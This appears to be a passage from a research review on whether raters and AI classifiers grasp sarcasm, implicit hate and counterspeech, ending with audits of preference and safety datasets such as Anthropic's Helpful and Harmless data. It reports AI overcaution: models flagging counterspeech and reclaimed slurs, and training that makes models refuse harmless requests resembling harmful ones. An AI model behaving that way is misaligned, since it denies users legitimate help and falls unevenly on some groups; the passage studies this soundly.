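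Writers' labels can be wrong too. One writer complained of losing a follower after admitting to being unwell, and ended with "Dontcha love Twitter". The writer labelled the text non-sarcastic, but the researchers suspect this was a mistake. Some of the texts that raters seemed to wrongly label sarcastic may therefore have been sarcastic.

### What hashtags can show

Before researchers surveyed writers, many researchers treated hashtags such as #sarcasm as a sign of what the writer intended. For a dataset published in 2013, Ellen Riloff and colleagues collected 1,600 tweets with a sarcasm tag and 1,600 without, removed the tags, and asked raters to label each tweet sarcastic or non-sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of the tweets. Raters had labelled 486 of the 831 tagged tweets (58 per cent) non-sarcastic, and only 26 of the 1,001 untagged tweets sarcastic.

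The 58 per cent figure is not the share of sarcasm that raters miss. A tag can name the topic of a tweet, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and raters were right to reject such tweets. Writers may also add a tag when they expect readers to miss the sarcasm without it, so by removing the tags, the researchers took away part of the message and left raters with unusually hard cases. People also write sarcastic tweets without tags. None of the tweets in iSarcasm carried one of the usual sarcasm tags, although their writers had meant 777 of them sarcastically.

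Oprea and Magdy looked for further evidence that tags and raters capture different things in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019). They tried to predict the labels in part of Riloff's dataset from each writer's earlier tweets, without using the labelled tweet itself. Their best model had an F-score of about 0.55 for the raters' labels and 0.83 for the tags. They concluded that a writer's history predicts what the writer intends better than it predicts what outsiders perceive.

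This comparison is weaker than it looks, because replacing the raters' labels with the tags also raised the share of tweets counted as sarcastic from 27 to 58 per cent. A model that called every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.43 on the raters' labels and 0.73 on the tags. Relative to those baselines, the writer's history helped by a similar amount in both cases.

The same problem affects a much larger drop in Oprea and Magdy's tests of classifiers, which scored up to 0.874 on an earlier set of tagged tweets but at most 0.364 on iSarcasm. Much of the drop occurs because sarcasm is rarer in iSarcasm. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.72 on the earlier set and 0.32 on iSarcasm. Even so, the best classifier barely beat that strategy on iSarcasm, while the raters clearly beat it with a score of 0.616.

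### Raters from different countries

If raters need shared background to recognise sarcasm, their own backgrounds should affect their labels. Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, asked two Indian linguists to label 2,278 of Riloff's tweets, which American raters had already labelled. Both linguists were women over 50 with thousands of hours of experience labelling English. They agreed more with each other (kappa 0.686) than with the American labels (0.524 and 0.508).

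Some of the disagreements have obvious causes. The linguists took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere because they hadn't considered that the writer might have a long commute, or that being sent home could mean losing the job. They weren't sure whether a tweet about working while the sun was out was a complaint, because sunshine is less of a treat in India. They couldn't judge a remark about a football team's forwards because they didn't know the players.

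Nationality can't account for all of this, though. Joshi and colleagues also had the linguists relabel 5,854 posts from American discussion forums. One linguist's labels had a kappa of 0.569 with the American labels and the other's only 0.288, although the two women shared a country, a profession and an age group. The study also uses the American labels as its reference, so it can't show which side understood the writers better. Joshi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the American ones. On the tweets, accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent with American training labels to 74.1 per cent with Indian ones. They found no statistically significant loss of performance, but the fall is too large for that result to be treated as proof that the raters' background makes no difference to a classifier.

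In *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) recruited raters from a wider range of backgrounds. They found that age, country and being a native English speaker all significantly influenced whether raters recognised the intended sarcasm.

Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPICo*, gathered judgements of irony on a larger scale, from 506 raters in nine languages. For the English part, 74 raters from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States judged 2,999 replies to social media posts. To see whether groups of raters read the same reply differently, the researchers used a polarisation index:

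$$P(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k} a(G_w)\,\bigl(1 - a(G)\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $a(G_w)$ is the agreement within one group about text $i$, and $a(G)$ is the agreement among all the raters, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is high when raters agree within each group but disagree between groups. In one exchange, two men found a reply cursing Zeus ironic and two women did not, so the index for gender was 1.

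When the researchers grouped the English raters by country, the average index was 0.26, against 0.25 for random groups of the same sizes. Generation had a larger effect, at 0.25 against 0.21. The small difference for countries is weak evidence that nationality hardly matters. Each English text had fewer than five labels on average, and the raters came from five countries, so a national group often consisted of one person and could contain no disagreement. With groups that small, almost any way of dividing the raters produces a similar index.

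Casola and colleagues also compared the raters from each country with everyone else, using only the texts that most raters from that country found ironic. For Indian raters, the index was 0.50 on texts in Indian English and between 0.35 and 0.39 on the other varieties. Readings therefore diverged most when Indian raters found irony in writing from their own country. Those raters may well have understood the writing better, but the dataset has no labels from the writers to confirm this.

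### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree closely about sarcasm. In *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) had three native speakers label 436 Yorùbá texts for sarcasm. All three gave the same label to 363 texts, or 83 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.766, about twice the pairwise kappas in iSarcasm.

Several features of the study made agreement easier. The raters had linguistic training, and the researchers developed the guidelines through a 20-example pilot and a discussion. About two-thirds of the texts came from BBC News Yorùbá, whose editors write for a general audience, whereas iSarcasm consists of personal tweets. The raters' shared command of the language probably helped too, as Jimoh and colleagues argue.

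The researchers gave each text the label that most raters chose, and didn't compare it with what the writer meant. The Yorùbá raters disagreed on 73 texts. At least one label on each of these must be wrong, so at least 73 of the 1,308 labels (5.6 per cent) are errors. The raters agreed on the other 363 texts, but the data put no upper limit on how many of those unanimous labels are wrong.

Raters can also make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions. Under the guidelines, raters had to look for a meaning contrary to the literal one. Raters who apply that rule consistently would all reject the hotel guest's remark about the half bottle of champagne because it was literally true, even though it was ironic.

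The three raters also differed in how many texts they called sarcastic, with one choosing 135 and another 200. If the writers meant 200 texts sarcastically, the first rater missed at least 65 of them, and if they meant 135, the second called at least 65 sincere texts sarcastic. The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to different thresholds, but only the writers could say which threshold was closer to what they intended.

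In Riloff's dataset, raters agreed closely with one another, but their labels often didn't match the evidence about what writers intended. Joshi and colleagues cite an average kappa of 0.81 for the original American raters, which is higher than the figure for Yor-Sarc. Those raters rejected 58 per cent of the tweets that writers had tagged as sarcastic. Tags are a poor guide to intention, as the topic tags show, but a great many would have to be misleading to explain a gap that wide. In the later English test, too, an average of 86 per cent of the raters' votes on a text went to the majority label, but slightly more than half of the majority's "sarcastic" labels were wrong.

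### A disputed emotion dataset

In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) describe a dataset they built at Google, partly to help make chatbots more empathetic and to detect harmful behaviour online. It contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers asked raters to identify the emotions the writer was expressing, so the labels are supposed to capture what writers meant.

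Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, took 1,000 random comments from the dataset and asked its own labellers whether the original emotion label was reasonably accurate. They found serious errors in 308. The original raters had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. They had also chosen approval for a comment that sarcastically compared paying a bill late to murdering children, and Surge AI suspects that the opening word "Yeah" misled them.

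Some errors came from missing context. One comment said that a man's "traps" hid the sun, which is hard to understand without knowing that it comes from a bodybuilding forum and refers to the trapezius muscles. A call for jail time based on race means something different in a forum about law than in one where people invent fantasy worlds. Even a rater fluent in American slang would need to see where such comments appeared.

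In other cases the wording was unfamiliar to the raters. They labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Hi dying, I'm dad!", a standard joke, as neutral. Knowing the name of the forum wouldn't have helped much, but a rater who knew these expressions could have labelled the comments correctly without any context. The McDonald's comment fits neither explanation well, since its words are plain and most people know that cold fast food is unpleasant. Carelessness is the most likely reason a rater labelled "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval.

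Demszky and colleagues had described the conditions behind these errors in their own paper. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw each comment without its author or forum. The researchers defended their choice of raters by citing a finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that finding came from a study of tone of voice, which has little bearing on whether someone knows Reddit slang. In a disclaimer, they listed the raters' background among several possible sources of bias that probably affected the labels.

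They also told raters to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion. Neutral makes up 26 per cent of the labels and covers both comments that express no emotion and comments that the rater couldn't interpret. A classifier trained on the dataset can't separate the two.

In a Google blog post on the GoEmotions dataset, Alon and Ko (2021) cited high agreement in its favour, since at least two raters had agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments. This measure is generous because each comment had three raters, and if no two of them agreed, the researchers brought in two more. At least three raters agreed on a label for only 31 per cent. Agreement was highest for emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude ("thanks") and amusement ("lol"). Demszky and colleagues suggested that emotions without such words may need more context, which sarcasm usually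 needs too.

Surge AI's figure of 30.8 per cent also needs caution. The company had a commercial interest in finding errors, and it used the audit to advertise its own labellers. Its reviewers saw the existing labels before judging whether they were acceptable, which may have primed them to look for mistakes. Sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, but Surge AI didn't ask the commenters what they meant, so the figure measures how often one group of readers rejected another group's reading. Many of the published examples are hard to defend, so the dataset clearly contains real errors, but the audit can't establish how many.

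A better test would compare raters' labels with the writers' own. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) makes this comparison and finds a significant mismatch for both human raters and language models. Human raters did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. This supports Surge AI's complaint about the choice of raters, but not its estimate of the damage.

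## Are veiled insults caught and quoted insults spared?

Raters often disagree about hostile texts that contain no abusive words, and classifiers miss many of them. Classifiers also flag some texts that quote abuse to reject it. Researchers know much less about how often raters make the same mistake.

A literal reader can miss veiled insults and wrongly condemn quoted ones. Such a reader might accept the chatbot's suggestion that a colleague explain something "slowly", because it contains no abusive words, and condemn a user who writes, "He called me an idiot in front of everyone," because of the word "idiot".

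Most of the research concerns hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. Researchers usually call hate speech implicit when it contains no slurs or other openly abusive wording, so the category includes more than veiled insults. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", which is meant literally, so a classifier that fails to flag it has made a serious error but hasn't missed an implied meaning.

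### How raters judge veiled hostility

The *Latent Hatred* dataset comes from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups between 2015 and 2017. ElSherief and colleagues filtered out tweets with openly offensive wording and asked crowd workers to sort the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. The workers read definitions and examples and had to score at least 90 per cent on a short test. Three workers labelled each tweet, and at least two of them agreed on 95.3 per cent of the tweets, but three people choosing labels at random would do so 78 per cent of the time. All three agreed on only 45.6 per cent.

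The intraclass correlation was 0.616, which ElSherief and colleagues describe as moderate, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. This statistic measures how much of the variation in labels comes from differences between tweets rather than between raters. The reported figure is for an average over several raters, so a single rater's label is less reliable. If the average covers the three labels on each tweet, the equivalent figure for a single label is about 0.35.

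The researchers then sorted the 4,909 tweets that the workers had called implicit hate into six types:

- grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism
- incitement, which includes praise for hate groups and their power
- claims that a group is inferior
- irony, such as mock horror that "Disney will be forced into hiring Americans"
- stereotypes and misinformation
- threats and intimidation, including threats to people's rights

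Crowd workers agreed on the type less than 30 per cent of the time in trials, so ElSherief and colleagues hired three research assistants and trained them on seven practice batches. The assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 on one set of 150 tweets and 0.55 on a later set. They judged that 756 of the 4,909 tweets, or 15 per cent, weren't hateful. For most tweets, one assistant overruled a majority of the crowd workers, so the 15 per cent figure is better evidence of disagreement than of mistakes by the crowd.

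Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, examined which kinds of indirectness divide raters most. Three native speakers of Persian each labelled 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022, and about 31 per cent of the tweets received the label "hate". Kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. Among the implicit tweets, agreement varied with the writer's strategy:

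| Strategy | Share of implicit hate | Raters' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 |
| Other indirect strategies | 16% | 0.58 |

Raters disagreed about cultural references mainly because some recognised an allusion and others didn't. One tweet mocks "Hassan the 'key-maker'", meaning the former president Hassan Rouhani, whose campaign symbol was a key. When raters disagreed about sarcasm, it was usually over whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical. Background facts could settle many disputes about allusions, but disputes about sarcasm need a clearer rule on what counts as hate. All three raters were women aged 25 to 35 who had lived in Iran for more than 20 years and held graduate degrees. A more varied group might have disagreed more.

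*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) found, to the researchers' surprise, that raters agreed more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate. Two trained raters labelled each of 5,000 tweets that combined text with an image, and an expert settled their disagreements. One possible reason for the result is that the raters' written instructions explained implicit hate in more detail, because the researchers had expected it to be difficult. Another is that members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, so a rater who doesn't know who is speaking can't tell whether the slur is hateful.

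Botelho and colleagues didn't test either explanation. If the codebook was the reason, other projects could get the same benefit just by writing better instructions. But the result covers only whether a tweet contained implicit hate, not which technique the writer used. Overall agreement was also low, with a kappa of 0.40.

All three projects treat the raters' final verdict as the truth, so they can't show how many veiled insults every rater passed.

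### How classifiers handle veiled hostility

ElSherief and colleagues trained several classifiers to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. The best, based on the 2018 language model BERT, had an F-score of 0.70. It labelled 36 per cent of the incitement and 30 per cent of the grievance as harmless, but only 9 per cent of the irony. The figure for irony is probably too low. The original data contained only 134 ironic tweets, so the researchers added more, partly by using an earlier classifier to pick out likely candidates. They acknowledge that tweets found this way may be easier to classify.

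The models in *ParsHate* did far worse. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on tweets from all ten years. Both had F-scores of about 0.84 on explicit hate, but only 0.04 and 0.06 on implicit hate. Llama 3 scored 0.02 on cultural references, 0.04 on sarcasm and figurative language, and 0.05 on other strategies. The differences between those three scores mean little, because only 7 per cent of the hateful tweets were implicit, which leaves about 170 for training and 40 for testing.

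Classifiers probably miss implicit hate more often than explicit hate in large part because they are trained on fewer examples of it. In Botelho and colleagues' dataset, 63 per cent of the hateful tweets were implicit, and their best text classifier recognised 94 per cent of the implicit hate but only 86 per cent of the explicit hate. They suggest that the mix of training examples may be the reason. But they found half of their tweets by searching for 17 terms, including "wall" and "caravan", so the classifier may have learned to recognise those topics rather than what the writers implied.

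Bokaei and colleagues also tested GPT-5, without training it on their data. GPT-5 flagged the joke about Rouhani's key, which both fine-tuned models missed. But it also flagged a sarcastic remark that the Iran nuclear deal was so good that people were still searching for its results. The raters had judged that remark critical but not hateful. Implicit hate made up 22 per cent of the hate that GPT-5 missed, against 31 per cent for Llama 3. But GPT-5 may not have caught more implicit hate, because it missed more hate overall (its recall was 68 per cent, against 79 for Llama 3), so its smaller share could be just as many tweets.

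Commercial filters often miss implicit hate too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five moderation services in 2024. Amazon's service missed 8 per cent of the hateful texts in a collection of mostly explicit comments and 52 per cent in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed 21 per cent in the first collection and 75 per cent in ToxiGen.

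Perspective's scores separated hateful from harmless texts better than its flags suggest. Given one hateful and one harmless text from ToxiGen, it scored the hateful one higher about 83 per cent of the time. Many hateful texts therefore scored higher than most harmless ones but still fell below the threshold for flagging. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless texts, so a lower threshold could have caught more hate with some extra false alarms.

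### Six ways to disguise hate

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, tried to improve detection by giving language models information about six common disguises, which they call codetypes. They took 43 categories from work on Chinese rhetoric and internet slang and narrowed them to ten. Three raters then sorted 200 Chinese posts into these categories, with a kappa of 0.43. The six most frequent categories covered about 80 per cent of the posts:

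| Codetype | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | The intended meaning clashes with the words | "Little fairy" as a contemptuous term for a woman |
| Metaphor | The speaker compares people to animals or things | Calling an overweight woman a whale |
| Pun | An innocent phrase sounds like an insult | A meaningless Chinese phrase that sounds like "bitch" |
| Abbreviation | Initials stand for a hateful phrase | "WPWW" for "white pride world wide" |
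| Argot | The expression belongs to a particular subculture | "Getting greened", Chinese slang for having an unfaithful partner |
| Idiom | The expression is colloquial or regional | A slang word for gay men that spread from Hong Kong |

Raters and models can handle many of these disguises by learning vocabulary. Someone who knows what "WPWW" stands for doesn't have to work out the writer's attitude from context, as a reader of irony usually does.

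Wei and colleagues described the codetypes in a prompt and asked a model whether a text was implicit hate. They also ran the text and the descriptions through a model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numerical representations.

The gain came mostly from training the classifier. On *Latent Hatred*, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an F-score of 0.33 when simply prompted. A classifier trained on its representations scored 0.63 without codetypes and at best 0.69 with them. For a smaller Llama 2 model, codetypes raised the trained classifier's score from 0.63 to 0.70. These gains are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of 21 variants. When Wei and colleagues put codetypes in the prompt, the results were mixed, and on the Chinese posts every variant lowered the larger Llama model's score.

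Wei and colleagues found that models given more detail about codetypes were also more likely to mistake neutral statements about sensitive groups for implicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a more selective approach that sorts texts by how much information a reader needs to recognise the hate and uses a different detection method for each group. The approach outperformed earlier methods on four datasets.

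### When a text repeats an insult

Counterspeech, which is speech that challenges hate, often has to repeat the offending words, but it only mentions them rather than using them as the hateful post does. Mistaking counterspeech for hate is similar to the error a chat model makes when it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

There is little evidence about how raters handle counterspeech. In the study by Botelho and colleagues, raters could label tweets as counterspeech, but their initial agreement on that label was only 15 per cent, against 29 per cent for hate and 69 per cent for tweets that fitted no category. The researchers attribute the low figures mainly to missing context. The final dataset contained just 113 counterspeech tweets, and the agreement figure doesn't show how often raters mistook counterspeech for hate rather than for an ordinary tweet.

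The fullest experiments on classifiers come from Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They cite earlier work that found mentions wrongly labelled as harmful in existing datasets, so some raters make this mistake, but they didn't test any raters themselves. They paired hateful posts with replies that experts had written to counter them. One post says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. They also paired misinformation about vaccines with replies that corrected it. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

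The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the hateful language. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech, and use for mention in 4 per cent of the hateful posts. For GPT-3.5, the rates were almost reversed, at 7 and 20 per cent respectively. The two models had similar average error rates, 12 and 13 per cent, so the main difference was that GPT-4 more often treated the words as the writer's own.

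When asked directly whether each text was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 per cent of the replies and missed 20 per cent of the hateful posts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the replies and missed 37 per cent of the posts.

The researchers tested whether the first error carried over into the second task by comparing replies that GPT-4 had mistaken for uses with replies it had correctly recognised as mentions. With hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the misread replies and 4.5 per cent of the others. This clear difference came mostly from misinformation. For hate speech alone, the figures were 12.5 and 6.9 per cent, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 37 per cent of the time if there were no link. An older version of GPT-3.5 did show a clear link for hate speech, wrongly flagging 53 per cent of the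 replies it had misread and 10 per cent of the others. Even there, the first error may not have caused the second, since some replies may be harder to classify in both tasks.

Other results suggest that the models relied on surface features. GPT-4 flagged 12 per cent of the replies that defended Jews but less than 1 per cent of those that defended migrants. It also flagged 29 per cent of the replies containing quotation marks and 7 per cent of the rest, although quotation marks are the clearest written sign of a mention. The comparison based on quotation marks is weak because the percentages imply that only seven replies contained them.

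Gligorić and colleagues then used the prompt to teach GPT-4 the difference between use and mention. They defined both terms, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and told the model to reason step by step. They also gave worked examples in which each text was classified as use or mention before it was judged hateful or not. False alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent, while the share of hateful posts that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. The examples alone reduced false alarms to 5.0 per cent, and the instruction alone to 5.4 per cent.

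Part of this improvement may come from the prompt, which gave GPT-4 a clearer rule for treating mentions. But GPT-4 still caught nearly as many hateful posts, so it hadn't just become more lenient overall. The trade-off was worse for GPT-3.5 on misinformation, where the same prompt cut false alarms by 73 per cent but also cut correct detections by 27 per cent.

### Tests of later classifiers

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date. Later audits have found related problems in other systems. Hartmann and colleagues report that the commercial services they tested in 2024 flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs too often. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that the best classifiers in several languages scored as most hateful. On average, 38 per cent were profane or aggressive but didn't attack a protected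 group.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined reclaimed slurs more closely by testing eight language models, half of them built for moderation. Their 300 posts contained slurs against black people, gay people or women, and at least five members of the group concerned had labelled each post. Cohen's kappa between the models and the raters' majority verdict ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, so some models agreed with the raters less often than they would have by chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed slur as harmful, though its makers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

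Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions to the prompt, much as Gligorić and colleagues did. The definitions helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, they added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules, and the model's F-score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient towards real abuse.

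A definition helps a model more with counterspeech than with reclaimed slurs, because the rejection of an insult is usually in the text of the reply. A post with a reclaimed slur may contain no sign of who wrote it. The raters judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and a model can't determine from a definition of reclaimed language whether that is true.

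## What do preference and safety datasets record?

Preference and safety datasets normally record only the raters' verdicts, not how they understood the text. Whether the labels reflect implied meaning therefore depends heavily on what developers ask raters to judge and which answers raters can choose from.

### What developers ask for

The contractors for InstructGPT had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", according to instructions quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). They could take hard cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75 per cent agreement. That cutoff could have excluded some good readers, because an applicant who recognised irony in a dialect the researchers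 didn't know would have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

Developers now publish much fuller accounts of how a model should work out what people want. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith want requests interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so offering one could be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want the argument rewritten, so changing the content would be too liberal. They want the model to look for the most plausible interpretation and ask when a request is really ambiguous. They also warn against treating a request as harmful because of its "superficial features". An earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles rather than judgement of the situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic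 teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what someone wants.

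Both documents set targets, which models can miss. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. For sarcasm, the difficult cases are messages that could also be sincere.

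Published aims don't determine what raters do, either. A rater works from a task description and two answers on a screen. If the task description covers intent in less detail than the published document does, the labels may not reflect the document's aims.

### Choosing between bad answers

In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset from 2022, many of the preferred "harmless" answers are harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have used it to train more than 200 models. Crowd workers talked to a model and compared two of its answers. For the "helpful" part, they asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful answer. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful answer. The other answer became the preferred one, even if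 it was also harmful.

Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm. In a passage that Coyne quotes, its researchers wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped the crowd's varied judgements would be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

This freedom helped with implied meaning, because a worker who noticed a veiled insult could count it as harm. But it also meant that workers judged very different things. Most took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. Others wrote prompts about farts, or asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, presumably hoping for a rude word. One asked whether time flows only forward. In training, a pair of answers to any of these prompts counts as much as a pair about a violent crime.

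Chehbouni and colleagues read a random sample of about 4,200 preferred answers, a tenth of the harmless part, and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | What the preferred answer did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information | 44.5% |
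| Harmful | Gave the harmful answer requested, or expressed harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the preferred answers did what a reader would expect of a "harmless" answer. The unhelpful group includes requests for more information, which can be sensible replies to ambiguous messages. Anthropic's constitution now recommends asking in such cases. Many of the other failures reflect the limited abilities of the models that wrote the answers.

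### How "less harmful" becomes "harmless"

The workers who preferred harmful answers may have been right, because the alternatives could have been worse. Suppose one answer to a provocation rates 90 out of 100 for harm and the other rates 70. The worker correctly prefers the second, and the dataset stores it as "chosen". That label is accurate as a comparison, but it becomes misleading when a developer uses the chosen answer alone.

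In their own experiments, Chehbouni and colleagues used an ordinary training recipe. Following the procedure of Rafailov's team, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers before applying DPO to the pairs. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate the answer that scored 70, without any information that the rater preferred it only because the alternative scored 90.

A literal reading can enter the data in the same way. Suppose both replies to the sarcastic thanks take it literally. One says "You're welcome!" and the other says "You're welcome! Enjoy your spreadsheet!" If the form doesn't let the rater reject both, she has to prefer one, perhaps the shorter. A model that learns to imitate the chosen reply also learns its misreading, even though the rater understood the message.

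Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found the same confusion in a second public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Developers who use DPO for safety normally assume that the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one unsafe. The researchers checked this by having a model judge (a language model used in place of a human rater), GPT-4o-mini, classify every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it classed 82.2 per cent of the chosen answers as unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. In Anthropic's dataset, it classed 87.2 per cent of the rejected answers as safe.

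The figure for Anthropic's data is less alarming than it looks because the helpful part makes up about 73 per cent of the whole dataset, and a rejected answer there may just be less helpful, such as the worse of two recipes. If the single-turn pairs have the same mix, and all the unsafe rejected answers come from the harmless part, then about 47 per cent of the rejected answers in that part are unsafe. This roughly fits the audit. Whenever the preferred answer was harmful, the rejected one should have been at least as bad, so at least 43.7 per cent of the rejected answers should be harmful.

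Kumar and colleagues cleaned the data by keeping only pairs in which a model judge rated the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. The labels therefore reflect safety only as the judge rates it. If a rejected answer was harmful because of a veiled insult that the judge missed, the pair was dropped, and a model trained on the cleaned data can't learn from it.

### Slurs and recipes

The two parts of Anthropic's dataset also differ sharply in vocabulary. Chehbouni and colleagues found words such as "oregano" and "squash" among the most frequent in the helpful part, while slurs and crime-related words were more common in the harmless part. The only topic the two parts shared was general conversation between worker and model. The researchers also searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Old", "young" and "American" were overrepresented in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish"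 appeared more often in the harmless part.

How Anthropic collected the data explains much of this. People trying to provoke a chatbot often use slurs or bring up minorities, while people who want help ask about everyday things like dinner. In a model's training data, the word "Jewish" therefore appears disproportionately in prompts written to cause trouble.

The labels don't correct this impression, because they don't mark whether a prompt used a slur against someone or only mentioned it. To learn the difference, a model would need examples of the same words in innocent requests, such as a user asking how to answer an antisemitic remark. A collection of deliberate provocations is unlikely to contain many. Chehbouni and colleagues report that training on the dataset can make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and that this over-refusal affects some demographic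 groups more than others.

### Would the same rater choose the same label again?

Some labels don't reflect a settled judgement. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and answer differently a few months later. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two datasets by comparing the scores that the same rater gave to very similar items.

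In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 comparisons between a person's repeat scores (19.9 per cent) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably find that answer balanced on one day and evasive on another.

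In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is. Across 673 comparisons from seven pairs of prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.7 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the inconsistency in the scores, because in four of the pairs one prompt really was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons.

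In the most extreme case, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels. One rater gave 100 to the version about overriding the boron controls and "ignoring alarms", but 0 to the version about maximising power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The second version sounds more like routine engineering, and a reader has to work out the danger from the plan itself. A careless click could also explain a single 0, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

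Inconsistent raters also affect the final labels. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The more consistent half of raters judged content about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this gap may come from the limits of the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

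Consistent raters can also be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and asking them the same question again won't reveal the difference if each sticks to one interpretation. A rater who takes every ironic thank-you literally would likewise get a perfect score on a consistency test.

### Do raters reward answers that fit the intent?

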